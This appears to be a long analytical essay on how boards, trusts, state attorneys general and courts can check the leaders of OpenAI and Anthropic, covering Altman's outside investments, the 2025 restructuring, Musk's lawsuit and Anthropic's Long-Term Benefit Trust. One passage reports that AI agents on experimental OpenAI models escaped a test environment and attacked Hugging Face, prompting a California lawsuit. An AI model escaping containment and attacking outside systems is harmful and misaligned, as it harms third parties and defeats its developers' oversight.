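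The financial pressure on directors has grown. OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was about ten times its valuation in the share sale that employees were awaiting in November 2023. Employees who kept their shares therefore have much more to lose. It is unclear whether staff own a larger part of the company than they did, because OpenAI's published figures combine their shares with those of outside investors. The recapitalization also abolished the limits on investors' profits, so investors who expect enormous returns have more reason to fight a decision that might endanger them.

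OpenAI depends on investors for computing power as well as cash. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) is openly hostile to Altman, but it draws on The Information's reporting about OpenAI's confidential listing documents. It says OpenAI had committed to $665 billion of purchases, including chips, energy and data centers. In the first quarter of 2026, 72 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, mostly the computing needed to run its models, went to companies like Microsoft that both invest in it and supply it. Lenders and suppliers who planned around Altman's expansion might want assurances from any successor.

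Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with computing power, so OpenAI has alternatives that it lacked in 2023. But OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032. If Microsoft again offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff, they could presumably continue working with much of the same technology.

The staff also still have influence. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a dispute in which Brockman gave way to employees. The dispute did not test anyone's power over Altman, the chief executive, but it shows that employees can also turn on the company's leaders. A board with the staff on its side would be in a far stronger position than the board was in 2023.

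### Can directors discipline themselves?

The most common criticism of this structure is that the Foundation cannot supervise a board made up of its own directors. Not For Private Gain argues that the power to appoint and remove directors would matter a great deal if the people holding it were loyal only to the charitable mission, but that it becomes "effectively meaningless" if directors who sit on both boards think mainly like directors of the business. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, similarly said that for people in both positions, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

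The special voting rights may protect the business's directors from outsiders. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI was considering such rights while it looked for ways to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. A right that stops Musk from replacing the directors also stops any other investor who wants to replace them because they seem too lenient with Altman.

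OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and keep its mission and commercial success aligned. This argument has some merit. Directors of a parent organization often sit on a subsidiary's board, and a Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would know less about the company and might be slower to notice problems. On safety and security, the conflict should in principle disappear, because directors must put the mission first on both boards.

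The other safeguards are modest. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but the Group's chief compliance officer helps provide it. The attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, but this is a remedy for serious failures and doesn't replace scrutiny by the board.

Kolter and Christiano are a better answer, because they have no duty to the Group's shareholders. But they are part-time directors with little help. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that by mid-2026 the Foundation still had no executive director, although it had begun looking in March. In September, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the business. Taylor had testified in May that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that ensuring safety was the Group's job.

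The Foundation can demand staff and other resources from the Group, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This right would be awkward to use in an investigation of Altman, since the staff the Group lent would work for him. The directors could hire outside lawyers, but it is unclear whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel.

The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the business. Its stake was worth about $190 billion after the March round, on the lower estimate, and it will receive more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favoring speed over caution. If dismissing the chief executive cut the Group's value by a fifth, it would also cost the Foundation nearly $40 billion, at least on paper.

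The criticism is therefore persuasive as an account of the Foundation, but less so as a prediction about Altman. The eight other Group directors can dismiss him without a second board, and if they are unwilling to do so as Group directors, they are unlikely to be more willing as Foundation directors. The overlap between the boards mostly removes a backup, which matters more if the Group's board does its job badly.

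### What the board has refused Altman

There seems to be no public record since November 2023 of either full board refusing Altman something he wanted. Kolter testified that his committee had formally asked for delays to two models and had met no resistance, but nothing indicates that Altman opposed the delays.

The recapitalization is an ambiguous case. In September 2024, reports emerged that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control and take billions of dollars in equity. Neither happened. But OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object, and there is no evidence that its own directors opposed either change. They approved the final terms unanimously.

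Altman's outside investments test the board more directly, because they can set his interests against OpenAI's. Through them, he can become much richer from OpenAI's decisions even without OpenAI stock. According to Wall Street Journal reporting retold by 新智元, at least ten companies in which he had invested heavily had struck deals with OpenAI or were negotiating them. They included the chipmaker Cerebras and Retro Biosciences, which works on aging. *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* adds that he has pledged shares in startups as collateral for a credit line, which he uses to invest in other companies.

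The best-documented case concerns Helion, which is trying to produce electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman has backed the company since 2015, invested $375 million in it in 2021 and chaired its board. In 2024 OpenAI signed a nonbinding agreement to buy electricity from Helion. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director with close ties to Musk, told the court in the Musk case that she found the agreement baffling because fusion was still speculative.

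Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million in Helion, and according to 新智元 he dropped the idea after strong internal opposition. This is the closest thing on record to a refusal, but 新智元 does not identify who objected. It could have been directors, finance staff or other executives, and only opposition from directors would show the board acting as a check on Altman. A vote or a written objection in the board's minutes would settle whether directors opposed the investment.

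Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as the two companies began discussing a larger partnership. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026) reports that he kept his financial interest and said he would recuse himself from the negotiations. Recusal is sensible, but he announced it himself, and there is no sign that the board required it. According to 新智元, his stake in Helion was worth at least $4.1 billion by June. The California agreement requires OpenAI to have robust conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman needs anyone's permission to keep such a stake while OpenAI negotiates with Helion.

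### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. But Altman said on a podcast that he was "zero percent" excited to run a public company.

OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation's powers will survive a listing unchanged. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that both the Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual powers will survive. Investment banks may argue that buyers will pay more for shares with a normal vote on directors. But the Group cannot grant that vote without the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before weakening its own right to appoint the board.

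If the Class N rights stay as they are, the Group would probably qualify as a controlled company, because the Foundation elects all its directors. The agreement with California would still require a majority of those directors to be independent.

New shares would dilute the Foundation further and make it easier for investors to remove directors. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15 percent, investors would need about 78 percent of the other votes instead of 86. Large funds that rarely act together would still find that difficult, and they could still remove no more than a third of the board each year.

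Disclosure may matter more to Altman personally than any of this. A listed company in the United States must report transactions above $120,000 in which its chief executive has a significant interest, and explain how it reviews them. If it listed, OpenAI would have to describe its dealings with Helion and similar companies every year. It would also have to publish the Group's bylaws, which would confirm how many directors are needed to dismiss him.

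## Attorneys general and courts as checks on OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a restructuring, backed by Altman, that would have left its nonprofit with a minority stake in the business and no control over it or its board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, the two states' chief legal officers, investigated the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Elon Musk fought the plan in federal court and later asked the judge to remove Altman from his job, but he lost in May 2026.

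### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

Under the December plan, a new PBC would have run the whole business, while the nonprofit hired its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that this was between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used.

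OpenAI's stated reason for restructuring was the need to raise money. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the company's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because they could not get ordinary shares. Those who did invest had required OpenAI to change its structure soon. The Japanese investor SoftBank could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring stalled, according to the newsletter Obsolete, which obtained the letter.

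Investors had also reportedly objected to the nonprofit's control since its board dismissed Altman in 2023. The plan would have ended the board's power to dismiss him again.

### Why two states had a say

A charity has no owners who can object if its directors give its assets away, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous to bring a lawsuit. American law therefore leaves much of the job of protecting those assets to state attorneys general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents its beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

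Bonta's authority comes from a California law on supervising charities, which also covers out-of-state charities that operate or hold assets in California. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that his office had asked how OpenAI planned to move assets out of the nonprofit.

A charity may sell what it owns, but it should get a fair price and spend the money on its purpose. Control of a leading AI developer is very hard to price. In February 2025 Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the value of the $30 billion stake it was reportedly going to receive. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham, and Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw it if OpenAI gave up its plan. The bid would still have made the $30 billion figure awkward to defend in court. If the nonprofit kept control, nobody had to price it, as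 OpenAI's lawyers argued in their letter.

If OpenAI had refused to change the plan, the attorneys general would have had to sue to stop it, because neither had the power to veto it. California requires charities to get the attorney general's consent before selling a hospital they run, but that law does not cover AI companies. In April 2025, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits, labor groups and foundations, had petitioned Bonta for an order blocking the restructuring, a proper valuation of the nonprofit's assets, and the transfer of those assets to charities independent of OpenAI.

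It is unclear whether a court would have granted any of the three remedies. OpenAI disputed the legal basis for all of them, and it kept open the argument that California had no authority over the internal affairs of a Delaware corporation. But even a lawsuit that the states might lose was a serious threat, because it could have taken years and OpenAI had promised its investors a quick restructuring.

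### From the reversal to the agreements

On May 5, 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman told employees that this would not change.

The new plan did not satisfy critics. Not For Private Gain had listed six safeguards that the December plan threatened, and it found that the new plan would abolish one, the limits on investors' profits, and still endanger the other five. The PBC's directors would have had to weigh profits against the mission even in decisions about safety. SoftBank's finance chief said that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed".

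The attorneys general kept negotiating until October and also used the review to raise other concerns. In September they met with OpenAI and wrote to its board about ChatGPT's conversations with children, citing news reports that linked such conversations to suicides. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the attorneys general reminded the board in this letter that OpenAI's restructuring was subject to their review. In the final agreement with California, OpenAI promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

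California signed its agreement on October 27, and Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" with very similar terms the next day. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two documents. Its comparison also covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
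|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the business through its board | None beyond its shares | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | Almost none | Over the nonprofit's powers and the new agreements |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the limits | About 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares |

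The third row shows that the officials were also defending their own authority. They supervise charities, not PBCs, so if the nonprofit had given up control, they would have had little say over how OpenAI pursued its mission.

Not For Private Gain still considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but calls it a substantial improvement on the original plan. In May, OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. Their denial was true of the plan announced ten days earlier, but they were answering a petition from April, which Obsolete points out accurately described the plan at the time.

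### How much the officials changed

OpenAI and the states agree that the attorneys general influenced the board's decision. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the board made it after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Jennings's office credits its own "prompting", along with Bonta's. None of them is neutral, since elected officials like to claim victories and OpenAI would rather credit a friendly dialogue with regulators than a lawsuit by a rival.

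Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, before OpenAI had formally announced its restructuring plan, and hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help. Her spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state rarely intervenes like this, and that when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital.

Critics could not block anything themselves, so they influenced OpenAI mostly through the attorneys general. Both the petition and Not For Private Gain's first open letter reached the officials less than five weeks before the reversal. This timing suggests they helped, although Delaware had been investigating for six months by then. The critics' effect on the final terms is easier to see, because in May Not For Private Gain proposed that the PBC's charter put the mission above profit, and in October the states obtained a clause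 that does this for safety and security.

Investors mostly pushed in the opposite direction because they wanted a simpler company with ordinary shares. But their deadlines made a long fight with the states expensive for OpenAI, and SoftBank's relaxed reaction suggests the May concession did the company little harm.

Musk's lawsuit probably had a smaller effect. In March 2025, a federal judge refused his request to block the conversion until his case was decided, but offered him an early trial, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. In April, Bonta's office denied him "relator" status, which would have let him sue in California's name. Musk had no court order against OpenAI when it changed its plan, but the prospect of a trial gave the company another reason to keep the nonprofit in charge.

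The officials therefore deserve most of the credit for the October terms and, less certainly, a large share for the May reversal. Letters between the states and OpenAI from early 2025 would show whether either attorney general had threatened to sue.

This check has been tested on one of Altman's decisions, and the result has lasted so far. The test was weaker than the events of 2023 because Altman publicly supported the compromise, got much of what he wanted, and was never at risk of losing his job.

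### The agreements as a continuing check

The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General's Office (2025) has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. It works mainly by giving the state information. It does not mention Altman or give the state any say over who runs OpenAI.

The 21 days' notice that the Foundation owes California before weakening its rights over the Group's board also applies to:

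- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the Group's mission
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21 days start only when the notice includes all the important facts, so OpenAI cannot use up the time by sending a vague letter. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. But the state has no veto, so if Bonta disliked a proposal, he would have three weeks to talk OpenAI out of it or go to court. OpenAI can replace its chief executive without giving notice.

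OpenAI must also make senior managers available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain argues that these duties could produce more oversight in practice than the old structure, under which the attorneys general had broader authority but no regular occasion to use it.

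OpenAI faces no fixed penalty for breaking its promises. California would have to sue in San Francisco's Superior Court, which could presumably order OpenAI to keep them. Bonta's agreement not to object to the restructuring also depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI misled him, he could argue that his agreement no longer holds. However, a judge would probably hesitate to undo the restructuring after the March 2026 funding round.

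The attorneys general have at most a very indirect power over Altman. Charity law lets them intervene if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, but they would have to persuade a court that the directors had violated their duties by failing to act against him, and courts give directors a lot of room for judgment.

### Investigations since the restructuring

Neither state seems to have publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its agreement so far. EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, but there is no sign that he reopened it. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, concluded that the Foundation had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

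But California has sued OpenAI under other laws. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

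Several states wrote to OpenAI in August. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complained that OpenAI had let the agent run without its usual safeguards and had not confirmed that the test environment was isolated. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November.

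The suit names both the Foundation and the Group as defendants. It relies on California's unfair business practice and public nuisance laws, which apply to any company, rather than on charity law. The state seeks civil penalties and an injunction. The injunction could force Altman to change how OpenAI tests its models. The penalties could take money from the charity that Bonta is supposed to protect, if the court makes the Foundation pay them.

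Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If that is true, the agreement's regular meetings have not made OpenAI much more open with the state when something goes wrong.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and later founded a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves unjustly and of breaching a charitable trust by misusing money given for a charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

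On April 7, 2026, three weeks before the trial, Musk told the court that he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their leadership positions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026) reports that he also wanted to reverse the restructuring and restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organization. OpenAI objected that changing the requested remedies so late raised many new issues, according to *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'* (Perlman, 2026).

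The court never reached the question of removal. On May 18, after about three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The deadline was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

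The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had betrayed a charity. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not need to consider Microsoft's role or OpenAI's argument that Musk's own misconduct should bar him from relief.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There seems to have been no public news of the appeal since. It would be hard to win, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune).

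### Could a court remove Altman?

A court could probably remove a chief executive on claims like Musk's, but only in an extreme case. Judges have long had the power to remove trustees who misuse charitable property. Before removing Altman, Gonzalez Rogers would have had to find that Musk's donations created a charitable trust, that Altman had breached it, and that a milder remedy, such as returning money to the nonprofit, was not enough.

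Altman is also a corporate director and officer, not a trustee in the ordinary sense. Delaware law lets its Court of Chancery remove a director whom a court has already found disloyal, if the director acted in bad faith and removal is needed to prevent irreparable harm to the corporation. Only the corporation or one of its shareholders or members can ask for this. The provision does not cover officers, so Altman could lose his board seats this way and remain chief executive. A judge could also bar him from that job, but courts generally leave the choice of managers to the board.

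An attorney general would be in a better position than Musk to ask a court to remove Altman. State officials do not have to prove that they gave OpenAI money under particular conditions, and California's Government Code gives its attorney general ten years to sue a charity or its directors over misused assets. The verdict against Musk does not stop the state from suing, though no attorney general appears to have sought Altman's removal.

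## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from 2023 to the 2026 listing

Anthropic has never had a nonprofit parent, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. Its outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, which Stokel-Walker noted was almost exactly three years after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The Trust was also about three years old by then, but its appointees had held a board majority for only weeks. There is no known case of the trustees opposing Dario Amodei.

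### The original design

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for Anthropic's 2021 Series A funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic spent the time until then reworking it with outside lawyers and academics. In 2023 Anthropic created the Class T stock and gave all of it to the Trust. It called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not yet ready to present it as an example to others.

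The Trust has five seats, and its trustees own no Anthropic shares. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews, and since then the trustees have chosen their successors. Each trustee serves a one-year term, and the others decide whether to renew it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments to the Trust and consider their views. Amodei therefore has a say, but no vote, in choosing the people who can replace most of Anthropic's board.

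The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their work. The company may refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or when a request would clearly cost far more than it was worth. The trustees still depend on management for most of what they know, as boards usually do.

The Trust is legally a "purpose trust", which means it has no beneficiaries. Beneficiaries can normally sue trustees who misbehave, so the rules of a purpose trust have to let someone else enforce it. Anthropic can enforce this Trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough.

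The trustees' purpose also extends beyond safety to seeing that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. In 2023 Helen Toner could argue that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its nonprofit's mission, but Anthropic's trustees would find it much harder to make that argument about Anthropic.

Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to check new models for catastrophic risks before rushing them to market. The trustees' main tool is the power to choose directors, but the company must also warn them before certain major steps. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which examined the company's charter in June 2024, found that they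 would get five days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock with half or more of the votes. The trustees could not veto such a sale themselves, so they would have five days to persuade their directors to block it or to replace those directors.

### How the Trust got its majority

The Trust's share of the board was to grow from one director out of five to two and then three. It would get its third seat in May 2027, or eight months after the board confirmed that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and AI Lab Watch found that the Trust would be entitled to two seats in July 2024 and three in November 2024.

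The trustees filled the seats much more slowly than that.

| The Trust's entitlement | Due | Director who brought it to that number | Appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five seats | September 2023 | Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 |
| Two of five | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 |
| Three of five | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | February 2026 |
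| Four of seven | Unclear | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 |

Anthropic did not say who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment. But when Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the seven directors, which is possible only if Liddell was one of them. His arrival had therefore given the Trust three of the six sitting directors, not yet a majority.

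Anthropic kept its original promise that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. But the Trust could have had a majority in November 2024 and went without one for another 17 months. Neither the company nor the trustees seem to have explained why. One likely reason is that the Trust was short of trustees, with only three from April 2024 until June 2025. Suitable directors may also have been hard to find, since many people who know the AI industry well have a stake in it. Or the trustees may have been content with a board on which the founders and investors had more votes.

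The directors chosen by the Trust lost their majority in May 2026, when Kreps stepped down after two years on the board, leaving three of them and three other directors. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes that he had a conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that the trustees pushed him out, so his departure is weak evidence about whether they would remove anyone. His seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch.

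### Three directors against three

Anthropic amended its certificate of incorporation in September 2026, and loops reports that under the new version the chief executive breaks tied board votes. The rule applies only if the chief executive is also a director, as Amodei is, and has no conflict of interest in the vote.

The three directors whom the Trust had not chosen were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan voted to postpone an expensive data-center contract and the other three voted to sign it, Amodei would cast an additional vote to break the tie and win four to three. To defeat him, the Trust's directors would have to persuade his sister or Razavi.

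On a motion to dismiss Amodei, however, he would lose the additional vote because he would have an obvious conflict of interest. The rule does not take away his ordinary vote, and if he used it, the result would again be three to three. A tied motion fails, so he would keep his job.

If Amodei stayed out of the meeting, however, the three could dismiss him by three votes to two. If Amodei, his sister and Razavi all stayed away, the other three could not vote, because Delaware law normally requires four directors to be present on a seven-seat board, even when one seat is empty. Anthropic's bylaws could change some of this.

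If the Trust chose a fourth director, there could be no tie with all seven directors present and voting, and the Trust's four could dismiss Amodei without other support. Like Ines Moss at Tern, he would keep his own board seat, which the common shareholders fill.

Four votes might not always have been enough under earlier versions of the certificate, because certain decisions needed the consent of either the investors' director or 61 percent of all the directors. The Trust's appointees would have fallen short with either three of five seats (60 percent) or four of seven (57 percent). A private contract with investors listed these decisions, and outsiders do not know whether dismissing the chief executive was one of them. According to loops, the September certificate no longer contains the rule, but the private contract probably still gives the investors' director some powers.

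The tie-break may also have been short-lived. In October, loops described the certificate and expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the listing.

### Could shareholders override the Trust?

Before the Trust's first appointment became public, AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinizes AI companies, argued that the trustees might have very little power. Anthropic and its lawyers had both disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but neither had said how large. If a few investors held most of the votes, they might strip the trustees of their powers as soon as the trustees did something they disliked. The threat alone could deter the trustees from opposing them.

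There is a reasonable case for some kind of override. Trustees who choose each other are hard to remove if they prove incompetent, and Anthropic argued that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. AI Lab Watch accepted that somebody might need to intervene if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, but it objected to the secrecy.

The missing numbers turned out to be in Anthropic's certificate, which AI Lab Watch obtained from the state of Delaware. Until November 2025, a change to the Trust's powers needed either 75 percent of all the shareholders' votes or a majority within each of three groups:

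- the founders
- the holders of Series A preferred stock
- the holders of other preferred stock with votes

After that date the single threshold rose to 85 percent. The alternative became 75 percent of the founders' voting shares, half of the Series A stock and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock. Three quarters of the board also had to approve. On a board of five or seven, two directors together could block that approval, and from May 2025 the Trust had two appointees on the board.

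These thresholds weaken the criticism considerably. No single investor could override the Trust, and even all the investors together could not if the founders objected and held more than 15 percent of the votes. Amazon and Google, the two shareholders that AI Lab Watch mentioned as a possible danger, had no voting shares. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes the holders of its nonvoting Class N stock as mainly "strategic business partners".

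But the founders' influence over the override is a problem if the Trust is meant to check Amodei, who is one of them. In a fight over his job, he and his co-founders would have helped decide whether the Trust kept its powers. They would have needed investors' support, but OpenAI's investors took only days to back Altman in November 2023.

Later evidence suggests that the certificate may not allow an override at all. In the September 2026 version, loops found no provision that would let other shareholders overrule the Trust. The Trust's special stock, originally 1,000 shares and now one, can become an ordinary share only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agree.

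This protection may not be new. In 2024 AI Lab Watch noticed a clause that seemed to stop Anthropic from taking away the Trust's powers while the Class T stock existed, but thought this reading "seems crazy" and set it aside. General Delaware law makes the reading look more plausible, because a charter amendment that harms the special rights of one class of shares normally needs a vote of that class, and the Trust owns all the Class T stock.

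If the certificate has no shareholder override, the agreement that governs the Trust may well have one. Morley and colleagues wrote that the same amendment process applies to the certificate, the trust agreement and the Trust's main contracts with Anthropic. The trust agreement was not public when loops wrote in October 2026, but loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

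AI Lab Watch also worried that Anthropic and its shareholders could easily subvert the Trust through their right to enforce the trust agreement. In a later comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, its author reported hearing from an independent person that this right is normal under Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules. The author had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious. The explanation is consistent with how a purpose trust works, since someone must be able to enforce it. Still, a company could pressure its trustees by accusing them of breaking rules that outsiders cannot read.

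Other documents were also secret. The certificate refers to a "Voting Agreement" that the Trust has apparently signed, and loops points out that it could oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, criticized the company for still not having disclosed the rules governing the Trust.

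Calling the Trust "powerless" therefore seems too strong, though it was a fair suspicion in early 2024, when Anthropic had published none of the numbers. The Trust had real formal power over the board, but a broad coalition of founders and investors could probably have taken that power away. The listing changed the balance again, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust.

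### The trustees and their expertise

Only one of the original trustees, the chair, is still on the Trust.

| Trustee | Background | Served |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | 2023 to April 2024 |
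| Kanika Bahl | Runs the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Runs a national security think tank | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
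| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

The Trust has not had its full five trustees since Matheny left in December 2023. When there are only three trustees, two can presumably outvote the third, so two people whom no shareholder elected may control most of Anthropic's board.

Christiano, the founding trustee with the most obvious expertise in AI safety, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's trustees have since come from fields such as diplomacy, law, economics and physics. Mowshowitz writes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In its registration statement, Anthropic still describes the Trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but it is hard to find AI safety expertise in the careers of the four current trustees.

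When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic (2026) defended the trustees' range of backgrounds, saying that transformative AI would have significant implications for global health, international security and society as a whole, and that the Trust's composition reflected this. Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis of 2008, which gave him some relevant experience of acting quickly when experts disagree. Stubbs has written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

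The lack of specialists would matter more in some crises than in others. Trustees do not need to understand neural networks to conclude that a chief executive has lied to the board, and experienced administrators may handle a dismissal better than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. But if Amodei and his own safety researchers disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, the trustees would have to decide whom to believe. They could ask Anthropic for resources to investigate and could presumably consult outside experts, but they would still have to recognize that there was something to investigate. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are not AI safety specialists either. Narasimhan's experience is the closest to relevant, because he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry.

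In August, after seven months as a trustee, Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, but that rule does less to protect their independence if they can leave for a well-paid job there. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did on the Trust. A mandatory waiting period would remove this concern, but it is unclear whether the trust agreement has one.

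### No public conflict with management

The Trust is untested as a means of removing or overruling the chief executive. There seems to be no record of it removing a director, refusing to reappoint one or choosing one against Amodei's wishes. No trustee appears to have publicly criticized a company decision. In July, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but gave no example of it doing so.

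The trustees' public statements are friendly to management. When Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, Bahl praised how seriously Anthropic's leaders took safety, and Robinson said the company remained in good hands. Such praise is usual in a company's press release, but they may also have meant it. If they did, the Trust had no reason to oppose anyone.

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, assesses its progress toward five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety. It closes with a commentary from the Trust. The commentary gives the trustees a regular chance to disagree with management publicly, though in a document that management publishes. Even a harsh commentary would only be advice, and would not show whether a decision the trustees made against Amodei would stand.

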